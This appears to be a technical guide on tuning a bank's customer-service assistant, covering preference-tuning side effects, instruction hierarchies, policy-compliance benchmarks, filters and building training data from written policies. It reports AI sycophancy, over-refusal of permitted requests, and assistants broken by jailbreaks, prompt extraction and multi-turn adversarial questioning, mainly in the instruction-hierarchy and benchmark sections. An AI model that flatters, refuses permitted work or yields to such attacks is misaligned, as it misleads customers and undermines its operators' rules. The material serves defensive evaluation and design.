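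For every failure, the leading method beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The agents' methods also outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures that the researchers tackled, though the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. One method takes the model's response to a plain question and trains the model to respond the same way when the user adds pressure. The bank can copy this method without writing thousands of answers, but it should not expect to fix the problem completely, because two runs on sycophancy closed only 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

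### Long and heavily formatted answers

Judges tend to prefer longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing, and models tuned on their preferences learn to write longer answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's choices wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained to prefer the larger model's answer in each pair.

Developers can also overcorrect when they try to remove a reward model's preference for length. Fein's team took correct solutions to school mathematics problems and had a model lengthen them from about 171 words to 477. An older reward model picked the long correct solutions over wrong ones far more reliably than it picked the short correct ones. Several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to remove this preference, were more reliable with the short correct solutions and sometimes favoured a concise wrong solution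 over a long correct one.

Length-controlled scoring estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. As *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, it fits a regression to the judge's choices. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{A beats B})=\sigma\big(a+d+\varphi\tanh(\Delta\ell/s)\big)$$

where $a$ is the difference in ability, $d$ adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length and $s$ is its typical size. The tanh function limits the effect of very large differences. To get the controlled score, the evaluator sets the length term to zero. If $a+d=0.1$ and the length term is 0.46, a raw win rate of 64% becomes 52%, and most of the apparent improvement disappears. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), one trained model's score on hard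 prompts fell from 20.4 to 17.3 after this kind of correction.

The bank should check whether answers keep getting longer while the controlled win rate stays flat. It can also count headings, bullet points and bold phrases, and add terms for them to the regression.

One remedy for overly long answers is to balance the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the reward model's training data. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) does this and also applies a length penalty. Length penalties alone may not achieve much, since *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) found that two common kinds shortened answers only slightly during repeated rounds of DPO.

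Fein's team had better results by editing the reward model. They averaged its internal vectors for long and for short correct answers, took the direction $p$ between the two averages, and removed that component from each new vector $h$:

$$h'=h-(p^\top h)\,p$$

Across five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between answer length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04. When the edited reward models chose the best of 64 answers, the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five. The team did not test the method in reinforcement learning.

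### Loss of variety

Tuned models often give nearly the same answer each time, even when many different answers would be acceptable. The formula for the best possible model explains part of this. Suppose the reference model has ten equally likely ways to open a reply, and the reward model scores one of them 0.3 higher than the rest. That opening's share rises from 10% to 69% with $\beta=0.1$, but only to 23% with $\beta=0.3$.

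Reward models can favour answers that resemble a particular language model's style. Fein's team measured how closely answers matched the style of each of ten language models and compared this with the rewards. The correlations had an average magnitude of only about 0.1, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. A language model trained on such scores may drift towards one model's phrasing regardless of quality. The clustered values in Zhang and colleagues' survey showed that content converges as well as wording.

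To measure variety, the bank can sample 20 or more answers to each open question, group those that make the same points, and compute

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. This is the effective number of different answers. In the example of ten openings, it falls from 10 to 3.7 with $\beta=0.1$, and to 9.3 with $\beta=0.3$. The bank should want low variety when customers ask about a penalty, where only one figure is right, and higher variety when they ask for ways to save on household bills.

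Developers using GRPO may notice a loss of variety in the model's answers during training. If all the answers in a group are nearly identical and get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A growing share of such groups can mean that the model has mastered the task or that it no longer produces varied answers, so developers have to read the answers to tell which.

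A larger $\beta$ or an earlier checkpoint preserves more of the reference model's variety, but neither adds kinds of answer that the reference model rarely gives. To add those, the bank needs more varied candidates in its preference data. It can get them by asking one model for several deliberately different answers, as Zhang and colleagues did. Their results show that this works for collecting data, but they don't show that a model tuned on the data keeps the variety.

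### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal often begins when the model learns a shortcut from its training examples. Suppose the bank adds 300 examples in which the assistant declines to recommend a fund, and no other example mentions funds. The rule "decline whenever the word *fund* appears" then fits all the data. The assistant may refuse to tell a customer the share fund's fee, although the bank publishes it and bank policy requires the assistant to state it.

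Paired tests show whether tuning has made an assistant refuse requests it should answer. Each pair contains a forbidden request and a permitted one with similar wording. For a bank's assistant, these could be "Which of your funds should I buy?" and "What does your share fund charge?" The bank should report the refusal rate for both kinds of request. Suppose tuning raises refusals of forbidden requests from 60% to 96%, and of permitted ones from 2% to 45%. The assistant now refuses more of the requests it should refuse, but the gap between the two rates has narrowed from 58 points to 51, so it has become worse at telling the requests apart.

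If customers are rephrasing simple questions and more conversations are being passed to staff, the model may be refusing harmless requests. The bank should first check that the model is responsible, since a separate policy filter can also block them.

Developers can fix this by adding the permitted twins of refused requests to the training data with full answers, so that the word *fund* no longer predicts a refusal. The preference data should also include pairs in which both answers are safe but one is more useful. When Xu and colleagues removed such pairs from their DPO data, safety rose but helpfulness fell sharply.

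Alignment training can improve safety without increasing over-refusal. In a separate experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the team rejected any attempt that increased refusals of harmless requests. The best remaining attempt used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

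### Loss of other abilities

Preference tuning can lower a model's scores on tasks outside its training data, an effect that researchers call the alignment tax. InstructGPT is the classic case. PPO reduced its scores on several public language tests, so Ouyang and colleagues added ordinary text prediction to the objective:

$$J_{\text{mixed}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining data}}\big[\ln\pi(x)\big]$$

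The weight $\gamma$ sets how much the pretraining text counts. According to *Large Language Models*, including this text in training reduced the performance losses without lowering labellers' preference for the model, but some losses remained, including in translation.

Tuning can still weaken a model's other abilities. Chen's team checked general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following after each attempt, and disqualified methods that caused a clear drop. Knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten chosen methods, but scores on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

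Those five methods passed because the test was too small to show that any one drop was real. With 200 prompts and a score near 70%, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so two scores must differ by nearly 13 points before their ranges stop overlapping. The bank would need about 3,600 prompts to detect a 3-point drop by the same standard. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt usually requires fewer. All ten scores fell, which suggests a real decline even though no single result proves it.

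The bank probably has no access to the original pretraining data, but it can mix in open text or ordinary requests with the original model's own answers. It can also average the weights from before and after tuning:

$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

With LoRA, this means multiplying the added matrices' product by $\lambda$. Averaging requires no further training, so the bank can quickly compare values such as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. But behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights, so a model with 70% of the change might keep nearly all of the investment rule or lose much of it. Each version therefore needs the policy tests as well as the ability tests.

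### How one dataset can cause several side effects

Suppose the bank saves money by asking customers to label all 2,000 of its comparisons. One pair answers the customer who believes that early closure is free. The first answer opens with "Great question!", agrees, and lists the account's benefits in bullet points. The second says that the penalty is £40. The customer prefers the first, and that one label rewards agreement, length, formatting and a stock opening all at once. Across the dataset, the bank might find these patterns:

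| Pattern in the comparisons | Likely side effect | Change to the data |
|---|---|---|
| The preferred answer agrees in 60 of the 80 pairs where the customer is mistaken | Sycophancy | Relabel these pairs against the published terms |
| The longer answer wins 1,400 pairs | Long answers | Balance the pairs by length |
| 1,100 preferred answers open with the same phrase | Loss of variety | Sample answers with different openings |
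| The preferred answer is a refusal in all 150 pairs that mention funds | Over-refusal | Add permitted questions about funds |
| No pair asks for a summary or a translation | Loss of other abilities | Mix in ordinary requests |

The bank can count all of these before it trains anything. It should also correct them together, because fixing one can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model using GRPO with a penalty for every token. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training left both confidence and accuracy at their starting levels. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a team that checked only length and multiple-choice results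 would have missed these side effects.

At the bank, a length penalty might remove the sentence explaining that the fee differs for joint accounts but leave the false "yes". Lamparth's team recommends a short training run or best-of-N sampling with at least two starting models, while tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as accuracy. The bank should add its paired refusal test and a count of distinct answers, and repeat all of these checks whenever it changes the reward.

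## Choosing where a company rule should live

The bank can train a rule into the model's weights, or it can put the rule in the system prompt, in a document that software retrieves when a question seems to call for it, or in a filter outside the model.

A system prompt is quick to edit, and the model reads it in every conversation. A retrieved document is just as easy to edit, but the model reads it only if the search finds it. If a customer asks where to put spare savings, the search may return the page of savings rates and miss the page that forbids investment recommendations. A filter can stop a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the customer, so it can catch some of the main model's mistakes. But it usually passes or blocks the whole text, so it can't repair an answer that is partly right. A rule trained into the weights needs no space in the prompt and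 no search, but it is the slowest to change.

### Why a system prompt binds the model

The chat template marks which text is the system prompt and which is the customer's message, but pretraining doesn't teach the model to rank one above the other. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models often gave a system prompt the same priority as text from users or web pages. They proposed an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of the sources of instructions, and used supervised examples and RLHF to tune GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow it.

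The model had to learn from the data when to follow a lower-ranked instruction and when to ignore one. For compatible instructions, the team split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request together. For conflicts, a model wrote system prompts containing rules, such as never giving legal advice, and then user messages meant to make the model break them. The training target was the answer the model would have given without the user's instruction, or a sampled answer that had passed a separate check against the rule. If neither was possible, the target was a refusal.

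The tuned model was 63% better at resisting attempts to extract its system prompt. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safety training, rose by more than 30%, although its training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

A system prompt therefore has only as much authority as the vendor's tuning gave it. The bank's own tuning might weaken that authority if its examples never show a customer asking for something the system prompt forbids.

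OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the company's current order of priority as system, developer, user, tool. OpenAI writes the system message, and a business that builds on the model writes the developer message. The bank's "system prompt" would therefore rank below OpenAI's rules and above the customer's requests. Text that a tool returns, such as a web page, ranks lowest.

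Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the ranking as a shrinking set of acceptable replies. Start with the set $S_0$ of all possible replies and go through the roles from the highest rank down. If $A_i$ is the set of replies that satisfy role $i$'s instructions, then

$$S_i=\begin{cases}A_i\cap S_{i-1} & \text{when at least one reply is in both sets}\\ S_{i-1} & \text{when none is}\end{cases}$$

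The bank's rule allows only replies that recommend no investment. If the customer asks for an answer in French, some of those replies are in French, so the model can follow both instructions. If the customer asks for a recommendation, no reply satisfies both, and the formula discards the customer's request. If the customer asks for a fund's fee *and* a recommendation, the formula, read literally, would discard both requests because it treats each role's instructions as one set, even though the bank wants the question about the fee answered.

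Guo's team trained GPT-5 Mini on this ranking with reinforcement learning. An attacking model wrote a message meant to make the assistant break a simple rule, then revised it based on the result. A short program scored the assistant's replies. Across 16 benchmarks, the assistant followed the higher-ranked rule in an average of 94.1% of cases, up from 84.1% before training. Against people who adapted their attacks, the share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The tuned model's win rate against an older OpenAI model, a measure of chat quality, fell from 71% to 66%.

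According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models learn fewer than five ranks of instructions, and it is unclear whether they can handle many more. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses preference tuning to teach five. One of them, for each user's settings, sits between the developer's prompt and the user's message. The bank shouldn't assume that writing "rule 3 outranks rule 7" in a prompt will work as well as a ranking the vendor trained.

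### How firmly the ranking holds

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between instructions of different rank. On average, rules in the system prompt held against the user's request 84.6% of the time. Limits on topic and stance, the category closest to the bank's investment rule, held 93.8% of the time. Requirements to retain specified details from a record held only 68.7% of the time, which matters if a customer asks for a fee without the conditions attached to it. Results on these conflicts also varied widely by model, with GPT 5.4 averaging 98.3% and Qwen 3 235B averaging 60.4%.

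Wording also affected how often models followed a rule. On 99 matched cases, they followed a plainly stated rule 78.3% of the time. Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised this to 93.2%. A still stricter version also prescribed the exact refusal. It scored 85.0%, but to pass, models had to give that refusal as well as follow the rule.

Models did worse when the conflicting instruction came from a tool's output, sticking to the user's task in 69.6% of cases. Adding a detailed warning about tool text to the system prompt helped only partly. This is a good reason to use retrieved documents for facts, not rules. The investment rule has the lowest rank if it appears only in a retrieved document, so a customer's request may legitimately override it. The bank should put the penalties in the documents and use the system prompt to tell the model to state them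 exactly as published.

### What happened to company rules in COMPASS

*Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow the policies of eight fictional organizations, each in a different industry. One is a financial company whose assistant may state published product terms but may not give investment advice. The COMPASS benchmark has 5,920 queries of four kinds: plainly permitted requests, permitted requests that look prohibited, plainly prohibited requests, and prohibited requests worded to make their purpose less obvious.

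The team put each policy in the system prompt. A permitted request counted as a success if the assistant gave a substantive answer within the policy. A prohibited request counted only if the assistant explicitly refused *and* broke no rule. The team then tried three remedies on five models: a firmer instruction to refuse, eight worked examples in the prompt, and a filter. The filter was a small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, that read the policy and labelled each request "allow" or "deny" before the assistant saw it. These are the average success rates for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B:

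| Setup | Plain permitted | Borderline permitted | Plain prohibited | Disguised prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in system prompt | 98.8% | 88.8% | 27.8% | 12.8% |
| Firmer instruction to refuse | 99.0% | 88.3% | 26.9% | 12.8% |
| Worked examples added | 98.9% | 85.6% | 32.4% | 19.0% |
| Filter added | 93.8% | 36.5% | 96.7% | 57.2% |

The assistants handled nearly all plain permitted requests correctly but refused only a minority of prohibited ones. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, refused only 13.0% of the plain prohibited requests and 3.3% of the disguised ones. With examples, Claude Sonnet 4's score on disguised requests rose from 20.5% to 33.9%, while Gemma's fell from 18.6% to 12.2%.

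Choi and colleagues write that the filter brought every model above 96% on both kinds of prohibited request, but their table supports this only for plain requests. For disguised requests, the table shows 54% to 61%. The filter also cut success on borderline requests, which are permitted but sound suspicious, to between 35% and 38%, so the assistant failed nearly two-thirds of the customers who made them.

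Adding retrieved documents barely changed average success on disguised requests, which fell from 12.4% to 10.8% across all the models tested. The documents contained background for each question and not the policy, so this result doesn't show how well rules kept in documents would work, but it suggests that better information won't make an assistant refuse. Tuning looked more promising. It raised two small models' success on disguised requests from 0% to over 60% at a company left out of their training.

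Firmer wording helped a lot in IH-Benchmark and not at all in COMPASS, but it addressed a different problem in each. The IH-Benchmark wording was an instruction to resist an override, while the COMPASS wording was an instruction to refuse at once. Many of the COMPASS failures were answers that broke no rule but also didn't refuse.

A prompt can also increase refusals without improving the model's judgement. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two effects in 13 models. If a model refuses a share $H$ of unsafe requests and a share $F$ of safe ones, then

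$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher $d'$ means that the model tells the two kinds of request apart better, and a lower $c$ means that it refuses more of both. Compared with prompts that encouraged answering, prompts that encouraged refusal lowered the average $c$ from 0.553 to 0.302, and every model moved in that direction. Differences in $d'$ were small and inconsistent. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.3, that change in $c$ would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 72% to 80% and of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

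These were general safety requests, and the three newest models answered only 28 to 30 each. Still, the bank should rerun its paired refusal test whenever it makes its prompt stricter.

### Why another benchmark found far fewer violations

*PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about plain requests. Its benchmark, PBSuite, contains 300 fictional company policies from 30 industries, and the researchers tested six models on 1,100 prohibitions from these policies. When the system prompt contained the policy, the models clearly broke it in 0.2% to 3.9% of answers to a single prohibited request, compared with 9.6% to 19.0% when the prompt left it out.

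Most of the disagreement comes from the scoring. PBSuite measures whether the answer violated the policy, with a headline figure that counts only the most explicit violations, while COMPASS measures whether the assistant refused. Suppose a customer asks which fund to buy, and the assistant explains each fund's published fees and suggests seeing an adviser. PBSuite would probably pass that answer and COMPASS would fail it, but the bank might be very happy with it.

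COMPASS's breakdown supports this explanation. For plain prohibited requests, 63.1% of answers were not refusals but broke no rule, and only about 11% broke a rule. PBSuite's looser count, which includes borderline violations, ranges from 1.2% to 12.4%, so the two benchmarks give similar results when they measure similar things. For disguised requests in COMPASS, about 25% of answers broke a rule.

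Those COMPASS figures may be too low, because the judge saw the answer without the question, and an answer like "Yes, that would suit you" looks harmless on its own. Choi and colleagues also had a model sort the failed answers to disguised requests into types of failure, but every type was a violation, so the results can't be used to count how many of those answers were harmless. The bank should decide before testing whether it needs an explicit refusal or only an answer that follows the rule. For investment questions, a useful answer without a recommendation is usually better than a refusal.

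PBSuite's results for long conversations are more worrying. In these conversations of up to seven turns, one model planned how to lead the assistant from permitted questions towards a prohibited one, and another wrote the customer's messages, adapting them to the assistant's replies. The share of rules broken ranged from 25.1% for GPT-4o to 84.4% for Qwen3 8B.

A rule counted as broken if any of five attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, 25.1% would mean a success rate of about 6% per attempt, and 84.4% about 31%. Attempts on the same rule probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the rates per attempt are probably higher.

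Five of the six models did no worse when the prohibited request followed two to four ordinary questions than when it was asked on its own, so length alone was not the problem. A clear system prompt may therefore be enough for most customers, but a persistent adversary can often get past it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may resist better. The bank should also consider who would be harmed. If a customer spends seven turns tricking the assistant into naming a fund, the bank has a compliance problem, but tricking it into revealing another customer's balance harms that other customer.

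### When one question involves several rules

A single customer question can involve more than one company rule. Someone might ask, "What does your share fund charge, and would it suit me if I retire in ten years?" The assistant must state the fee without recommending the fund. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that 47.6% of a sample of 1,000 real requests to deployed chatbots involved more than one rule, and that errors were about three times as common on those requests.

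The COPAL benchmark tests such combinations of rules at 30 fictional companies. For each of 900 questions, it specifies what the answer must contain and what it must leave out, so it doesn't treat every good answer as a refusal. When questions tested one rule at a time, five models had error rates of 2.4% to 4.2%, similar to PBSuite's figures for single requests. When questions combined the same rules, the rates rose to between 15.9% and 49.3%. Longer questions were hardly any harder than shorter ones, so length doesn't explain the increase.

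The nine models had an average error rate of 33.1% on combined rules, and GPT-5.5 had the lowest, at 15.9%. Liu and colleagues selected the questions to expose failures, and a simpler way of generating them produced far fewer errors, so the bank shouldn't expect a third of its ordinary answers to be wrong. But the comparison between single and combined rules is still credible, and a bank that tests each rule separately will miss these errors.

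Seven of the nine models had the most trouble when they were allowed to answer but had to meet a condition first. Models often answered before meeting it. At the bank, the assistant might have to ask which account the customer holds before quoting a penalty. The bank can avoid relying on the model to ask by having its website request the account and pass it along with the question.

For the rule in the share-fund example, the bank should filter the model's answers, where a sentence recommending a fund is visible. A filter that reads only the customer's question would either block it and withhold the fee, or let it through without preventing a recommendation.

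### Filters that read the policy

Older filters learn fixed categories of harm. The COMPASS filter reads a written policy each time it runs, so the bank could change it as quickly as a system prompt. How well this works depends heavily on the model that does the reading. Choi and colleagues compared three, and these are their results for the fictional financial company:

| Filter model | Borderline permitted requests passed | Disguised prohibited requests blocked |
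|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 30.9% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.3% | 84.0% |

Choi and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between blocking too much and blocking too little. Gemma's results fit that description, but Gemini Flash blocked far more disguised requests than GPT-4.1 Nano while allowing almost as many borderline ones. The bank should therefore compare several filter models on its own questions before accepting a trade-off.

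When few questions are prohibited, even a filter with a small error rate can block more legitimate questions than prohibited ones. Across all eight organizations, GPT-4.1 Nano wrongly blocked about 5% of plain permitted requests. If 100 of every 10,000 questions to the bank were prohibited, a filter this accurate would block about 97 of them and about 500 legitimate ones. The bank could send the flagged conversations to staff, or to a slower and better model, instead of refusing them.

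Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*, tried to build filters that check requests against company rules, using six open models that an organization could run itself. The test has 225 requests and nine rules of a technology company, and the filter must classify each request as allowed or identify the rule it breaks. The models' best accuracies ranged from 33% to 55%.

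Those figures are even weaker than they look, because about 53% of the requests were allowed and a filter that passed everything would have scored the same. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, reached 53.3% in nearly this way, since it correctly identified the broken rule in fewer than 1% of all requests.

Asking about each rule in a separate prompt, with the plainest wording, cut the largest model's accuracy from 55.1% to 27.6%. One reason is that false alarms accumulate. If each of nine checks wrongly blocks 5% of allowed requests, and the errors are independent, together they block 37%. The bank should filter only for the few rules where a failure is expensive.

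### Access rights belong in other software

Some rules depend on who is asking. A customer may see their own balance but not a neighbour's, and a branch manager may see records that a trainee may not. Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, trained models to enforce rules like these in fictional organizations with 20 roles. Software added the user's role before each question, where the user could not edit it.

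The best models made the right decision about 90% of the time, but a model with 90.0% accuracy granted 18.9% of unauthorized requests, and one with 89.3% granted 25.2%. When users falsely claimed authority in their messages, accuracy was 70%, or 87% if training had included such claims. Adding or changing a role also required retraining. These models had at most 8 billion parameters. Larger ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but a bank can't accept even a small chance of showing one customer another's account.

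The bank doesn't need to take that chance, because ordinary software can decide these cases exactly. The bank's login system identifies the customer, and the database returns only that customer's records. The assistant can't reveal a balance it has never received, however cleverly someone asks. The bank should also keep customer records out of its tuning data, because everyone who uses the assistant uses the same weights.

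Actions need the same protection. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, a system prompt that banned all tool use was followed only 53.2% of the time when users asked for something that needed a tool. If the assistant must not make payments, the bank should not connect it to the payment system. If it is allowed to make some payments, the payment software should check each one against the customer's permissions, regardless of the model's output.

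### Assigning the bank's rules

The bank can place each remaining rule by asking how often it changes, how much harm a failure would do and how soon a change must take effect. The first question comes from Red Hat and already rules out training the model on penalties and interest rates, because they change often. Training suits rules that stay the same for years and that the assistant still breaks when given a well-tested prompt. If a failure would do serious harm, enforcing the rule in more than one place is justified, because a filter may catch what the model misses.

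| Rule or information | How often it changes | Cost of failure | How soon a change must apply | Where to put it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly tone, short answers | Rarely | Low | Weeks | System prompt, or weights if the prompt gets too long |
| State terms exactly as published | Rarely | High | Days | System prompt, then weights if tests still fail |
| Current penalties and interest rates | Often | High | At once | Retrieved documents, with a program to check the figures |
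| No investment recommendations | Rarely | High | Days | System prompt and weights, with a filter on answers |
| Ask which account before quoting a penalty | Rarely | Medium | Days | Website software, with a reminder in the system prompt |
| Temporary notice about a service fault | Within hours | Medium | Minutes | System prompt |
| Who may see an account or move money | Constantly | Very high | At once | Login, database and payment software, never the model alone |

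## Turning a written policy into training data

Suppose prompting has failed for the bank's rules on published terms and on investments, and the bank now wants to train both into its assistant. The policy document is not enough on its own because it describes good answers but doesn't contain any. For example, the ban on investment advice that Choi and colleagues wrote for COMPASS's financial company covers "any guidance that constitutes investment recommendations under securities law", but doesn't specify what counts as guidance, so the training data has to include examples that show this.

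### Splitting the policy into clauses

To build COPAL, the benchmark for combined rules, Liu and colleagues first had a model break each policy into clauses with three fields. The trigger is the situation in which the clause applies, the scope is the part of the answer it governs, and the effect is what the assistant has to do. They sort the effects into six types. The shares below come from 14,309 clauses in fictional company policies, and another 1.1% fitted none of the six.

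| Effect | Example at the bank | Share of clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | The assistant may explain how a savings account works | 13.7% |
| Prohibit | It may not recommend an investment | 43.2% |
| Require-gate | It must ask which account the customer holds before quoting a penalty | 15.5% |
| Disclose | It must give the published penalty | 15.1% |
| Withhold | It must keep internal credit scores back | 0.5% |
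| Route | It must pass a report of fraud to the fraud team | 11.0% |

Prohibitions are by far the largest group of clauses, so a dataset with the same number of examples for every clause would contain many refusals. The bank should therefore decide the balance of examples separately from the number of clauses.

Its own two rules become:

| | Terms rule | Investment rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The customer asks about a price, rate, penalty or condition | The customer asks what to invest in, or whether an investment suits them |
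| Scope | The figure and any conditions attached to it | Any sentence that favours an investment |
| Effect | Disclose, exactly as published | Prohibit |

One sentence of policy often contains several clauses. If the bank wants the assistant to offer an appointment with an adviser after declining, that offer needs its own route clause.

A clause can also follow the policy's wording too closely. In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) describe a Fujitsu system that checks contracts against a company's negotiating rules. They had a model rewrite each rule to describe the outcome the company wanted to prevent, not just the phrases in the original. When a model judged five contracts directly, its accuracy was 76.1% with the original text, 82.0% with the rewritten rules and 84.4% with both. At the bank, "do not say that we recommend a fund" would become "do not lead the customer towards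 an investment", which also covers a remark about what other customers choose.

A compliance officer should read every clause next to the sentence it came from, because an error in a clause would carry over into every example built on it. When two language models checked 120 of COPAL's clauses against the source policies, they agreed on only 80.8%.

### Keeping changeable settings out of the weights

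Parts of a policy will be out of date within months. In *SIRF*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) dealt with this at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company that enforces around a hundred policies on its users' accounts. They trained the model on the slow-changing logic, such as why a certain behaviour is fraud. They left out settings such as whether a type of risk is currently active and how strict its threshold is, and handled those with adjustable thresholds and light retraining.

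The bank's rule to state the penalty exactly as published is lasting, but the £40 figure is a setting that can change. The table of terms in the training prompts should therefore show different penalties in different examples, such as £40, £25 or none, so that memorizing a figure doesn't help the model. The bank should also vary the settings in the investment rule, such as the fund names and the adviser's telephone number.

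The rules also change occasionally. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) addresses this by giving each version of a policy an identifier and training the model to answer from the identifier as it would from the full document. Other software chooses the identifier for each question. This shortens the prompt, but a new version still needs new training. The bank has only a few lasting rules, so it is simpler to keep them in the system prompt as well, where an officer can edit them.

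### Writing requests on both sides of each rule

COMPASS has a reusable procedure for writing requests. A model writes ten plain requests for each rule, and a separate check then identifies every rule each request touches. A permitted request passes if it matches the permission it was written for and no prohibition, while a prohibited request only has to match the prohibition it was written for. For the financial company's four permissions, the model wrote 40 requests, of which 35 passed. For its six prohibitions, the model wrote 60, of which 59 passed.

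The model writes borderline requests by altering plainly prohibited ones. It creates permitted requests that look suspicious by keeping the wording similar but changing what the customer wants. It disguises prohibited requests by hiding their purpose, for example in a hypothetical scenario, an analogy or a long story. Human reviewers who checked samples of these requests agreed with the automatic check about 90% of the time, so the bank should expect some wrong labels and have someone read the borderline cases.

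The bank's requests might look like this:

| Request | Terms rule | Investment rule |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, permitted | "What does it cost to close a fixed-term account early?" | "What does your share fund charge?" |
| Borderline, permitted | "I've lost my job and need my savings out today. What will you take?" | "I think I bought the wrong fund. How do I sell it?" |
| Plain, prohibited | "Just guess the penalty, it needn't be exact." | "Should I put my savings in your share fund?" |
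| Disguised, prohibited | "My neighbour paid £25, so put me down for £25 as well." | "Imagine you're 60 with £20,000 saved. What would you do?" |

In the terms column, only part of each prohibited request is off limits. The assistant may not guess or confirm the neighbour's figure, but it should still give the published one.

A model can write large numbers of the permitted twins that guard against over-refusal. *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach at Alibaba Cloud to train a detector of breaches of Chinese financial regulations. A model wrote a permitted twin for each of 55,920 prohibited questions, for example turning a question about how to fabricate financial statements into one about how to identify fabricated ones. To vary the questions, the team first expanded a few hundred keywords into 4,722 and wrote three questions around each. The bank could do the same,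 using its product names and the reasons people give for needing money as keywords.

Requests that touch several rules need a separate step, because a model writing examples for one clause at a time won't produce many of them. Four patterns covered 95.1% of the combinations that Liu's team accepted while developing COPAL:

- **Scope restriction:** the assistant may answer one part of the request and not another. A customer asks for a fund's fee and whether to buy it.
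- **Prerequisite gating:** the assistant has to meet a condition first. A customer asks for "the penalty" without naming the account.
- **Selective disclosure:** some details of a record are open and others are not. A customer asks why the bank declined a loan and what their internal score was.
- **Workflow transfer:** the request has to go to someone else. A customer asks about closing an account because a stranger has told them to move the money.

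It also helps to choose a likely mistake before writing the request. When a model wrote COPAL questions from the policies alone, two test models made errors on 4.03% of them. The error rate rose to 7.50% when the writing model was given clauses, and to 10.69% when it was also given combinations chosen by pattern. It reached 31.94% when the writing model was also given a specific mistake to elicit, such as quoting a figure before asking which account. These questions were for testing, but the bank's assistant also has more to learn from requests it gets wrong.

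### Writing the answers

Before anyone writes an answer, the bank should list what it must contain and what it must avoid. Liu's team calls this a handling contract. If $R_q$ is the required content for request $q$, $F_q$ the forbidden content and $H$ what the answer actually does, the answer passes when

$$R_q\subseteq H\quad\text{and}\quad F_q\cap H=\varnothing$$

For the customer who asks what the share fund charges and whether it would suit someone retiring in ten years, $R_q$ contains the published fee and the offer of an adviser, and $F_q$ contains any view on whether the fund is suitable. A full refusal is right only when the rules allow no useful answer, so a good response here might be: "The share fund charges 0.6% a year. I can't say whether it would suit you, but one of our advisers can go through that with you."

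The answer to the customer who wants to pay what the neighbour paid must state the published price of £40 and any conditions. It must not agree to £25 or speculate about the neighbour's account.

A model can draft these answers with the clauses and the table of terms in its prompt, and a second model, the judge, can check the drafts. On 200 answers that people had also labelled, a judge given the contract agreed with the human labels 80.5% of the time, compared with 56.5% when given the full policy. With the contract, it still missed 30.4% of the bad answers. If 10% of the bank's drafts contained an error and its judge performed equally well, about 3.4% of the answers that passed would still be wrong. Someone has to read at least the borderline and combined cases, which are the most likely to contain these errors.

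### Making preference pairs from likely mistakes

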